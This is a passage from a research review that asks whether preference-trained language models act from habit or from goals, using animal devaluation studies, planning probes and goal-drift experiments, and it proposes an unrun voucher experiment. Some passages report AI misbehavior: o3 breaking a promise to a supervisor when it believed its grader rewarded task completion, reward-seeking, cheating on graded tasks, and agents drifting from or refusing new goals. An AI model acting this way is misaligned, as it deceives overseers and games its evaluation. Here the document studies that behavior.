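The changed two-step task excludes the two rules above, but the agent could still succeed by learning one pair of rules for each arrangement of the transitions and using the extra input to choose between the pairs. Both arrangements appeared throughout training, so the agent never had to work out a new one. A test with an unfamiliar arrangement would be more convincing, because no rule learned for the old arrangements would fit it.

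### Language models on the two-step task

In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2022), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave the two-step task to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Its choices showed signs of model-based learning, although it failed badly at a causal reasoning task. CogBench, a set of seven psychology experiments run on 35 language models in 2024, also included the two-step task. The models' choices became more model-based when a prompt had them consider the general problem before answering. The prompt didn't change the weights, so training alone doesn't determine a model's score on the task.

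*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) applies a stricter standard to Centaur, a language model that its developers trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. Instead of asking only whether Centaur's choices match people's, the paper lists what an agent's architecture needs in order to do the two-step task:

- a way to adjust values gradually after each reward
- an internal representation of where each action leads
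- a memory that connects the first choice with the final outcome

Memory is one of the requirements partly because people rely less on model-based strategies when another task occupies their working memory. A language model with fixed weights could meet these requirements only through what it computes while reading the prompt, as the frozen recurrent networks did. Matching human choices doesn't show that it meets them, because a model trained on those choices can reproduce the pattern without the process that produced it in people.

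Language models, unlike rats and small recurrent networks, may also draw their answers from training text that describes the task and how people behave in it. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as the most important rival explanation for humanlike results from language models. They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled it out. The same concern applies to the two-step task, which has been in the literature since 2011. Rewording the task helps to show that a model isn't repeating published answers, but the model could still recognize the task in a new story.

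### Effort and persistence

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. The tests estimate a model's ability on parts of a task, then check whether it uses that ability when doing the whole task. For example, a model might first be asked only to estimate the heights of blocks, then need the same estimates to decide how to arrange them. Models consistently put less effort into the estimates when these were only a step in the larger task.

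Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on this measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, came closest. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts changed them only somewhat, which suggests a stable difference between models in how fully they use their abilities. But the tests never change the goal's value, so a model could score highly and still keep pursuing an outcome after it had become worthless.

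*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) comes closer to such a change. In one experiment, people and models pursued a goal while being offered alternatives, and the current goal was sometimes no longer the best one available. On an index where higher values mean more reluctance to switch, people averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, too seldom to calculate the index. Centaur completed about 20 goals on average, compared with 39 for people, although it was trained on human choices.

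Claude's persistence could count as strong commitment to a goal or as insensitivity to the goal's current value. Persistence alone doesn't establish either, because finishing a task can be sensible when switching would waste earlier work. All these models had also gone through several kinds of training, so their differences can't be attributed to one preference-training method.

### Finding plans inside a network

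Researchers can get around the ambiguity of behavior by looking for plans in a network's activations and changing them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent was a recurrent network trained by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. It performed three rounds of computation before each move and had no built-in model of the game or search program.

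Bush and colleagues used simple classifiers to predict, for each square on the board, how the agent would later enter that square or push a box off it. The classifiers did far better with the network's activations than with the board itself. Together, their predictions formed routes that connected boxes to targets. These routes changed as the network computed. In some puzzles, it began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the team made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the extra computation improved its plans.

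A classifier can find information that a network never uses, so the team then edited the plans. They built puzzles with a short and a long solution, and without edits the agent took the short one. They added activation patterns that represent the agent not going there along the short route, and a pattern pointing toward the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after these edits and after edits that used random patterns of similar strength.

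| Edited layer | Agent's own route, learned patterns | Agent's own route, random patterns | Box's route, learned patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but the learned patterns did better in every comparison. The plans also emerged at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time. These results are stronger evidence of planning than a model-based score on the two-step task. The agent faced puzzles it had never seen, so it couldn't have found its routes by following a short list of rules, and changing a plan changed what the agent did many moves later.

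The agent is flexible about how to reach its targets, but nothing suggests that it is flexible about whether to reach them. Every puzzle in training rewarded the same outcome, and nothing on the board can indicate that this outcome has become worthless. If people stopped valuing boxes on targets, the agent would presumably keep planning how to put them there. The successor learner has the opposite weakness. An agent can therefore plan and still fail a devaluation test, so planning alone is poor evidence that a policy would respond to a change in what people want.

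The network's design probably helped it plan, since it had memory laid out like the board and time to compute before each move. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another game and in a network of a different type. They cite earlier work by Jenner and colleagues that found look-ahead in a chess-playing network. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

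### What this leaves open for DPO

A policy can learn to plan without being trained with a planner, and it won't necessarily be habitual because it was trained without a reward model, so we can't tell from the training method whether a policy acts from habits or goals. But the clearest evidence comes from small networks trained by reinforcement learning, and little of the evidence from language models separates the effect of DPO from the rest of their training.

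DPO lacks some of the conditions that made those networks flexible. In the two-step task, rewards changed so often that no fixed preference could succeed, and the network received each reward as input. In ordinary preference data, people tend to favor the same qualities across many prompts, so a fixed tendency fits the data well. The preference labels affect the weights but never appear in the prompt. The model also learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, so it never receives the results of its own answers. DPO on such data therefore does little to train a network to track the current value of an outcome.

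Part of that reason can come from the data. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, the better answer depended on a preference stated in the prompt, which makes them closer to the changing rewards of the two-step task.

A language model may also have the necessary abilities before DPO begins, because its original training text describes many people who want things, change their minds and react to what others do. DPO could then strengthen the link between those predictions and the model's choices, as Berg and Kaiser's results with hidden pleasant and unpleasant states suggest, or it could add a fixed tendency on top of them.

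An invented example shows how such a tendency could go unnoticed in a policy that seems to adapt. Suppose the reference policy gives a long answer 50% of the time to an ordinary prompt, but only 10% of the time when the prompt says that long answers have become useless to the driver. With a reward gap of 2 and β set to 1, DPO then multiplies the odds of a long answer by 7.39.

| Policy | Long answers, ordinary prompt | Long answers, prompt with the news |
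|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 10% |
| After DPO, if the added tendency ignores the news | 88% | 45% |
| After DPO, if the added tendency disappears with the news | 88% | 10% |

Both trained policies give far fewer long answers after the news, so both would appear sensitive to the loss of value. But in the middle row, all of that sensitivity comes from the reference policy, and the part that DPO added works like a habit. The trained preference itself depends on what long answers are worth only in the last row. We can't tell from the trained policy's behavior alone how much of its flexibility DPO produced, preserved or weakened.

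## How could a devaluation test be run on a trained language model?

Schulz and Scheuber have designed, but not run, a devaluation experiment for an artificial agent. Their question comes from psychiatry: why do people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for outcomes they know to be worthless? One theory is that these patients have weak goal-directed control, and another is that long repetition has made their habits too strong. Experimenters can't give the same patient two different histories, but they can train identical copies of an agent differently and see which training produces the persistence.

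### The proposed experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. Train identical copies of an agent to respond to cues, one briefly and one at length. The copies learn from rewards for their own responses, and nothing in their input describes the behavior under study.
2. Make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change, or by telling the agent.
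3. Test the copies without feedback.
4. Check whether each copy knows which response earns which outcome.
5. Silence the pathway inside the network that links a cue directly to a response, and see whether the agent now stops responding for the worthless outcome.

The two theories make opposite predictions about an agent that persists.

| Theory | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Effect of silencing the cue-to-response pathway |
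|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Similar persistence after brief and long training | Impaired | The agent still persists |
| Excess habit | Persistence only after long training | Intact | The agent becomes sensitive to the loss of value |

The knowledge check matters for preference-trained models too, because an agent that persists without knowing what its responses bring may not have a habit.

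In the theory of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, repetition alone builds habits. Schulz and Scheuber leave this theory out because it makes the same predictions here as excess habit. Even a clear result for excess habit therefore wouldn't show whether the agent's habits contain cached values.

Schulz and Scheuber rely most on silencing, or disabling, part of the network. A devaluation task is so simple that an agent could solve it in many ways, so its responses are weak evidence of how it chooses. Silencing changes the network but not the input, so any change in the responses must come from the network. But an experimenter can silence a habit pathway only if it is separate from the rest of the network, and the components of current language models are usually entangled.

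Some small agents have separate components. Moskovitz and colleagues built an agent with a default network that they could disable. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot that acts on an internal variable called an intention. The robot draws its intention from a fixed distribution for habitual behavior and from a distribution that depends on the goal for goal-directed behavior. An experimenter could switch off either source separately. However, both kinds of behavior share the network that turns an intention into movement, so switching off a source would not remove a habit stored in that network.

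### Ruling out answers from the training text

As with the two-step task, a language model's answers might come from descriptions of such experiments in its training data. Schulz and Scheuber propose two checks for this.

One check is to put a description of the training, or the training examples themselves, in the untrained model's prompt and give it the same test as the trained copies. If the prompted model persists in the trained behavior as they do, the prompt was enough to produce the result, and the experiment can't show that training did anything more. If only the trained copies persist, training did something that the prompt didn't. Before drawing that conclusion, the experimenter has to show on a separate task that the model can use such a prompt, because a small model may not be able to. Even then the evidence is fairly weak, since reading examples and training on them can have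 different effects.

The other check is to have at least two models from other developers predict the result from the text that the tested model will read. They predict it once for a person and once for a model, under several wordings. The experimenter decides in advance how close a prediction must be to count as a match. If the predictions match, the result doesn't show whether the tested model changed or only continued familiar text. If they don't match and the result holds up in repeated runs, the experimenter has reason to look inside the network for a cause.

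Schulz and Scheuber re-examined a published study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell part of the way back after it read a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers what a person would score, and the models predicted the direction and size of both changes. The study's results therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or was producing a plausible continuation of the story.

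Devaluation may have the same problem, because text about habits describes persistence after long practice. If the forecasts predicted both the effect of training length and the result of the knowledge check, only silencing could still support one theory over the other. The plan is not entirely consistent here, because Schulz and Scheuber say elsewhere that forecasts suit changes caused by text in the prompt, whereas training by reward leaves its effects in the weights. Forecasts best suit the version of the test in which the experimenter tells the agent that the outcome is worthless, since other models can read that message too.

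### Experiments with copies and changed goals

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) has already carried out one part of this plan, training identical copies by consequences. Schulz rewarded pairs of copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in a two-turn game. In the stricter of two experiments, both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on a particular sequence of answers. Schulz then cleared the prompt and reset the training procedure's running statistics, so that only the weights carried over. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned a new task faster.

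Schulz's experiment shows how closely two histories can be matched. It wasn't a devaluation test, because no outcome lost its value, and Schulz didn't run a told copy. Schulz also read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of sampling answers, which removes sampling noise.

Other researchers have switched an agent from one goal to another. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as managers of a simulated investment fund. The agent's overall goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of its portfolio, but its instructions told it to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion. It then had to detect that the fund had passed $5 billion, sell its polluting stocks and buy clean ones. The profit phase lasted 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 trading quarters, and the longest phase averaged about 91,000 tokens.

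The team measured drift over the next ten quarters, with 20 runs in each condition. One score compared the share of the budget the tested agent spent on clean stocks with the share spent by an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. If that agent spent 80% on clean stocks and the tested agent 60%, the drift score was 0.2. A second score measured how much more of the tested agent's final portfolio was still in polluting stocks, compared with the other agent's.

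All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of its 240 runs, half of which included emails and news articles urging it to pursue profit. It was only slightly slow to sell in the hardest conditions. Models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

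This resembles overtraining, but all the practice was in the prompt and the weights never changed. The agents seem to have drifted partly by copying their own earlier behavior. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, agents with more of these replies in their prompts drifted more. They call this evidence suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The 20 runs for each model also continued from one recorded profit phase, so any oddity in that record affected all of them.

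*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with models released in 2025. These models kept to their goal for 30 quarters under pressure from emails and news, but several drifted when they took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually adopted it. People are also more flexible when they have time to think, so a devaluation test on a language model should include versions with and without written reasoning.

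In both studies, the agents received instructions about which goal to pursue. An agent could follow or ignore such an instruction without using any knowledge of the outcomes of its actions.

### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can also change a model's beliefs by training it on documents. Another model writes thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a world where some claim is true, and researchers then train the first model to predict their text. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used this method to test whether models do what they believe is rewarded by their grader, the process that scores their outputs, for example during training.

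The team trained two copies of the same model on matching sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then attempted a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, although they needed it to finish.

| Stage of OpenAI's o3 training run, without safety training | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
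|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A fixed tendency to use the tool can't explain the late-stage results. Longer training also went with more sensitivity to beliefs about reward, the opposite of what Adams found in overtrained rats. But o3 was trained with reinforcement learning against graders, which gives a model more incentive than DPO does to predict what a grader will reward. The documents also changed which behavior earns approval without changing the value of approval. The experiment is therefore closer to contingency degradation than to outcome devaluation, except that the change was described in text rather than experienced.

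Several details of the method would carry over to a devaluation test. Højmark and colleagues put the claims in documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt, or recognize it as a test. They left out examples of AI models acting on the claims because the model being tested might imitate them. They also had to give the two parties opposite preferences, because in early trials where the documents gave only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership would want it too.

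The team checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other tests, the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly. Models also sometimes failed to use a belief during a complex task even though they could state it when asked, so unchanged behavior is hard to interpret.

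According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), documents change a model's beliefs most effectively when they are consistent with one another and state the claim directly. Realism and the apparent credibility of the source matter much less. The resulting beliefs can still have less influence than researchers hope. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on graded tasks as compatible with good behavior, but later training in such cheating still caused wider misbehavior.

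Bad news about an outcome might make a model less active in general, which is another reason to include a second action whose outcome keeps its value. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports similarly broad effects from negative beliefs. In four sets of models, those trained to believe they were worthless were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than those trained to believe they were worthy. This difference was larger than other pairs of beliefs produced, but negative beliefs on any subject also changed the models' confidence and whether they gave up on hard problems.

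Researchers have used documents to give models beliefs about the world, their own situation and the behavior of AI systems. *Social Priors* (2026), which sorts the earlier work this way, adds beliefs about users. None of the experiments described here first trained a model to obtain an outcome and then made that outcome worthless.

### A design for DPO

The following design does that. It is an illustration that nobody has run, and all its numbers are invented.

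An agent uses two tools with arbitrary names to collect vouchers for a user. Calling "cedar" produces a green slip, which a front desk exchanges for a cinema voucher. Calling "maple" produces a yellow slip, which the desk exchanges for a museum voucher. The user likes both vouchers equally. Each call costs the user a small fee, so a call that brings nothing useful is worse than no call. In each request, only one of the two tools is available, and the agent either calls it or declines.

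A single model first trains on logs that show what each tool produces and what the desk gives for each slip. The logs contain nothing about whether a call is a good idea. This starting model then becomes the reference policy, and the experimenter makes three copies of it. All three learn from the same preference pairs, each containing one response that calls the tool and one that declines:

- One copy trains by DPO.
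- One trains by reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to the pairs.
- One trains by supervised imitation of the preferred responses.

Suppose the starting model calls each tool half the time, β is 1, and 80% of the labels favor the call. The best policy for both DPO and RLHF then calls each tool 80% of the time. The imitating copy should also reach 80%, because 80% of its examples are calls. The three copies should therefore behave alike before devaluation.

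The experimenter then tells the models that the cinema has closed for good and its vouchers are worthless, without mentioning the tools or the slips. In one version, this news appears in the prompt. In another, all three copies train on the same documents about the closure. A control condition uses news about a bakery unrelated to the vouchers. In half of the runs, the museum closes instead of the cinema, in case the models were already biased toward one of them.

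Each test request starts a new conversation, which ends as soon as the agent calls the tool or declines. No copy ever sees a result, and nothing carries over to the next request. The sensitivity score is

score = (V − D) / (V + D)

where V is how often the agent calls the tool whose voucher is still valued, and D is how often it calls the tool whose voucher is now worthless. If the agent calls maple 80% of the time and cedar 72%, the score is 8/152, or 0.05. If it calls maple 80% of the time and cedar 10%, the score is 70/90, or 0.78. A score of 0 means that the news made no difference between the tools, and a score of 1 means that the agent has stopped calling cedar entirely.

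Dividing by the sum avoids a problem with the index in the snack experiments, where people could be scored as insensitive just because they pressed slowly. However, the score can be high even when both rates are tiny. An agent that calls maple 2% of the time and cedar 0.2% scores 0.82 although it rarely calls either, so the experimenter should report both rates along with the score.

Detecting a small difference also takes many requests. With 200 requests for each tool, the gap between 80% and 72% has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could be chance. With 1,000 requests, the standard error falls to about 2 points. Reading the call probabilities directly, as Schulz did, removes this sampling error. The experimenter still has to repeat the training several times from different random starts, because collecting more answers from one copy can't show how much results vary between training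 runs.

Before interpreting a low score, the experimenter should ask each copy which voucher each tool leads to, and have it choose between the two vouchers with no tools available. If a copy still picks the cinema voucher, the devaluation didn't work on that copy. The experimenter should run these checks in separate conversations so that they don't remind the agent of the answer during the test.

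### Separating what training added

The test should include the starting model, since the trained copies' sensitivity may come from it, as in the example of the driver. Suppose the news lowers the starting model's rate of calls to cedar from 50% to 10%. Before the news, preference training multiplied the odds of a call by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1, so the trained copy called cedar 80% of the time. If training also multiplies the odds by 4 after the news, they rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the trained copy calls cedar 31% of the time.

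| Copy | Calls to maple | Calls to cedar after the news | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Trained to 80%, and the added tendency ignores the news | 80% | 31% | 0.44 |
| Trained to 80%, and the added tendency disappears with the news | 80% | 10% | 0.78 |
| Trained to 97%, and the added tendency ignores the news | 97% | 78% | 0.11 |

In the second row, training added only a habit, but the score of 0.44 looks like a mixture of habit and goal. The multiplication factor is a clearer measure because, after the news, it stays at 4 in the second row and falls to 1 in the third.

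The last row matters when the experiment varies the length of training. If every label favors the call, DPO keeps raising the call rate as training continues. The score then falls from 0.44 to 0.11, even though the added tendency never depended on the news. The tendency has only become stronger, but the falling score would look like a goal-directed action turning into a habit. If the labels are instead split 80 to 20, and each training request is used only once so that the network can't memorize its label, the call rate should stay near 80% however long training lasts. A falling score would then be much better evidence that practice itself makes the policy less sensitive.

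Earlier simulations can help in choosing the training lengths. Keramati and colleagues compared agents trained for 40 and 240 trials before devaluation, and only the agent with longer training failed to adjust at once. Moskovitz and colleagues used 20 training lengths, from 100 to 2,000 trials, before they stopped the reward for pressing. They measured pressing after 750 further trials, so their agents had time to relearn. The voucher experiment could use a similarly wide range, since nobody knows at what length a change would occur, but it should test each copy before it gets any new feedback.

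### Changing the route

In another arm, the cinema stays open and its vouchers keep their value, but the agent learns that the desk no longer gives anything for green slips. As before, the right response is to stop calling the cedar tool, which the news doesn't mention.

This arm corresponds to swapping the passages in the earlier building example, and closing the cinema corresponds to swapping the coins. Only a policy that works like the successor representation would respond differently to the two changes, stopping when the cinema closes but not when the desk changes its rules. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), a mixture of model-free and model-based learning also responds equally to both kinds of change, so a difference in response points to stored predictions.

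One piece of news might also be harder for a language model to use, because the slip is one step from the tool and the cinema voucher is two steps away. A copy that reasons step by step but sometimes loses track should therefore do worse when the cinema closes. A stored prediction would produce the opposite result.

### Interpreting the results

The table assumes that the copies accept the news and, except where stated, know which tool leads to which voucher.

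| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All three copies score near 0 | The trained tendency is habitual, whichever method produced it |
| All three score high, and the factor added by training falls to about 1 after the news | The trained tendency depends on what the voucher is worth |
| All three score moderately, but the factor stays the same | The sensitivity comes from the starting model, and training added a habit |
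| The DPO copy scores much lower than the copy trained with a reward model | Something about training with a reward model makes the policy more sensitive to value |
| Only the imitating copy scores low | Learning from comparisons makes the policy more sensitive than copying good answers does |
| A copy scores low and can't say which voucher cedar leads to | The copy lacks the knowledge it needs, so the test can't reveal a habit |
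| The score falls with longer training while the ordinary call rate stays at 80% | Practice makes the policy more habitual |
| A copy stops calling cedar when the cinema closes but not when the desk changes its rules | The policy uses stored predictions of where each tool leads |

If the DPO copy and the copy trained with a reward model scored differently, the reward model might not be the reason, because reinforcement learning also trains the policy on its own fresh responses. To help find the cause, a fourth copy could be trained with DPO on fresh responses ranked by the reward model, as Swamy and colleagues did with summaries. If it scored as low as the ordinary DPO copy, the cause would probably lie in the reinforcement learning step. If it scored high, the cause would be the reward model, the fresh responses or both.

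If every copy scores near 0, the test may be flawed. To check this, the experimenter can train a fifth copy on preference pairs for other tools and vouchers. Each prompt includes news about which places have closed, and the labels favor a call only when the voucher is still good. The experimenter then trains this copy on the original cedar and maple pairs. If it also ignores the cinema's closure, the test may be too hard or the news too easy to miss, and the other copies' low scores would be weak evidence of habit.

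The told copy is the starting model with a sample of the preference pairs in its prompt. If it keeps calling cedar after the news as often as the trained copies do, then reading examples of calls would be enough to produce the persistence, much as the investment agents seem to have copied their own earlier trades. If the told copy stops calling cedar and the DPO copy continues, the persistence is more likely to come from DPO's changes to the weights.

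## Where does the comparison with animal habits break down?

The voucher experiment closely follows the rat experiments, with tools in place of levers and a closed cinema in place of food that causes sickness. Ordinary preference training resembles the rat experiments much less.

### When the answer is both action and outcome

An experimenter can devalue a rat's food without involving the lever because pressing the lever and receiving the food are separate events. In single-turn preference training, where people compare single answers, the answer is both the model's action and the outcome that the person judges, so the training data contain no later outcome for an experimenter to devalue.

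Suppose people preferred pancake recipes that listed substitutes for missing ingredients, and DPO trained a model to add such lists. If the prompt then describes lists of substitutes as useless, the model could drop them without representing what they are for, because the prompt refers directly to what the model writes. The car example has the same weakness, because the news is about long answers, which are what the model produces.

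A better test would depend on what happens after someone reads the answer. The prompt could make substitutes pointless without mentioning them, by saying that the user is cooking in a fully stocked restaurant kitchen. A model that then leaves out the list of substitutes may have connected the list with its use to the cook. If so, it must have learned this connection from its original training text, because DPO's preference pairs end with the answer and don't show what happens to the cook afterward. But the model may have learned only that restaurant recipes rarely list substitutes.

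Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models did better work when an outcome they preferred depended on it. They first had the models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted its other choices with 94% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

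The judges could detect differences in effort, since they preferred the work 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the model to do well. The models also wrote worse for harmful causes than when the prompt named no sponsor, so the consequences had some effect on their writing. The ranked outcomes didn't affect how well they wrote, but this isn't evidence of habit. Nothing had taught the models that good writing brings about those outcomes, and a model trained to write well for everyone may have little room to try harder.

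Tasks with several steps restore the gap between action and outcome. Schulz and Scheuber regard reward training over many steps in a software environment as the closest match to an animal experiment, because what happens to the agent depends on its own actions. A single long answer can also contain such steps. Xu and colleagues divided models' solutions into paragraphs and had the model finish each solution several times from each break, to estimate how likely it was to reach a correct answer from that point. Each paragraph corresponds to a lever press, and the correct answer to food that arrives later.

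In the voucher experiment, the cinema voucher is separate from the tool call, but the preference label still applies to the call. Food directly strengthens a rat's lever pressing, whereas the voucher only gives people a reason to prefer the call. The experiment can therefore test whether the model uses the voucher's value, but it doesn't reproduce how a rat learns from food.

### Telling a model that an outcome is worthless

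A rat that got sick from its food still dislikes the food when it returns to the lever. A trained model can respond to the cinema's closure only if the prompt mentions it or further training puts the news into the weights. The same weights can therefore look goal-directed in a conversation that includes the news and habitual in one that doesn't. Continuing to call the tool without the news isn't evidence of habit, because even a perfect planner would do so if it didn't know the cinema had closed.

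Instructed devaluation in people is a closer comparison, but people have to remember the instruction. In Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' study, participants read that one reward would now cost them money, rated the rewards, and then took the test without another reminder. A language model has the instruction in its input every time it responds.

Reminders can hide weak goal-directed control. Moskovitz and colleagues describe people with damage to the prefrontal cortex who often went to a familiar place instead of the one they were supposed to reach. They did better with frequent reminders of the destination, but not with a warning that didn't mention it. A model could pass a devaluation test when it is told that an outcome has lost its value just before the request, but fail when a long conversation separates the two. Testing both versions would show how much the result depends on the reminder.

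Learning by instruction can also differ from learning by experience even when both produce the same behavior. In an experiment by Olsson and Phelps that Schulz and Scheuber describe, one group of people received shocks after seeing a face, another watched someone else receive them, and a third was only told that the face predicted shocks. All three groups later reacted with the same fear when the face was clearly visible. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only been told about the shocks did not react.

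Language models often use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when it is in the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* with sentences about fictional celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of a film. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, Gemini 1.5 Flash almost never picked the right name when given the description, but it nearly always did when all the sentences were in its prompt.

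A similar failure could look like a habit in the voucher experiment. To stop calling cedar, the model has to connect the tool, the green slip, the voucher and the closed cinema. If it learned these facts from different training documents, it might state each one correctly but not combine them when a request offers cedar. But when Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out inferences from the facts in the training data and added these to the data, fine-tuned models did much better, sometimes better than models given the facts in their prompts.

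Rats seem to store information in a form they can use for new purposes. In classic experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but hurried to the right place once they became hungry or thirsty. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested artificial agents in a similar way, using mazes with 20 objects. In each maze, 15 objects served as destinations during training, and the agents often passed the other five. When those five became destinations, the agents were much worse at reaching them than the original 15. Adding records of relevant past episodes to the agents' input helped, but a large gap remained.

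Animals also behave differently in different situations. In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, the same rats took devaluation tests in three places, one of which they associated with junk food. Before each test, they ate their fill of one of the two foods they had worked for, so their knowledge and their lack of appetite for that food were the same in all three places. The equivalent for a language model is to keep the news of the devaluation in every prompt and change the rest, such as the user's tone or the kind of task, because removing the news would test what the model knows rather than what controls its actions.

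### Is there a habit pathway to silence?

Experimenters can disable a rat's habit system or its goal-directed system separately, which helps them distinguish between explanations that predict the same behavior. Schulz and Scheuber give the example of animals that couldn't escape shocks and later failed to escape ones they could have ended. The animals might have learned that their actions made no difference, or they might be passive by default until they learn that they have control.

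Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats learned to end shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but in a new task the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Decades of behavioral evidence alone hadn't settled whether passivity is the default, but this result favored the idea that it is.

An ordinary language model is not designed with separate parts for habits and goals. Training can still create separate mechanisms, and researchers have studied how this happens in small transformers, the type of network used in language models.

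In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of symbols. Each sequence obeyed one of a fixed set of rules for how likely each symbol was to come after another. A network could memorize the rules and recognize which one applied, or it could estimate the probabilities from the input sequence, which also works for an unfamiliar rule. The team disabled connections one at a time to see which affected the predictions, and found distinct circuits for the two strategies. Networks limited to slightly modified versions of these circuits kept much of their performance.

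The separation can also be between directions in the weights. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a two-layer transformer could find an answer in its input or recall a memorized association. Learning was concentrated along four directions, three that supported finding the answer and one that supported recall. An experimenter might be able to remove the memorized association by subtracting its direction, even without a separate part of the network to disable.

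Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found much more overlap. They trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each input included two labeled examples, one from the same class as the character the network had to label, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The team tested what the network relied on by swapping the two examples' labels. Early in training, the network followed the swapped labels. Much later in training, it gave the label it had learned for the character, as long as that label appeared in the input.

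The shift happened mainly in the first layer. Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, so disabling that layer would probably disrupt both. Longer training had an effect similar to that of overtraining in rats, but the test changed the correct response rather than the value of an outcome. The shift also depended on the data. When the example and the test character were the same image, the network kept following its input.

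These three studies separate information in the input from information in the weights, which is different from separating goals from habits. A model can respond habitually to a phrase in its prompt, and a planner can use a map stored in its weights. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model.

Xu and colleagues studied a much larger network, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They disabled the 1% of units in its second layer that best predicted whether it would solve a problem, by setting their activations to zero. Accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, compared with 77.0% after they disabled the same number of random units. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another.

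This suggests that the units matter more for reasoning than for recall, but it doesn't identify a pathway for goals. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen units may have unusually large activations, in which case disabling them would do wider damage. To separate goals from habits as the rat studies do, an experimenter would need one intervention that removes sensitivity to devaluation and another that restores it in an overtrained model.

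A designer can make this easier by building two networks, as Moskovitz and colleagues did. Their control and default networks had the same inputs and the same number of units, but only the control network came to represent the current goal. Adding pressure to keep the default network simple was enough to produce this difference.

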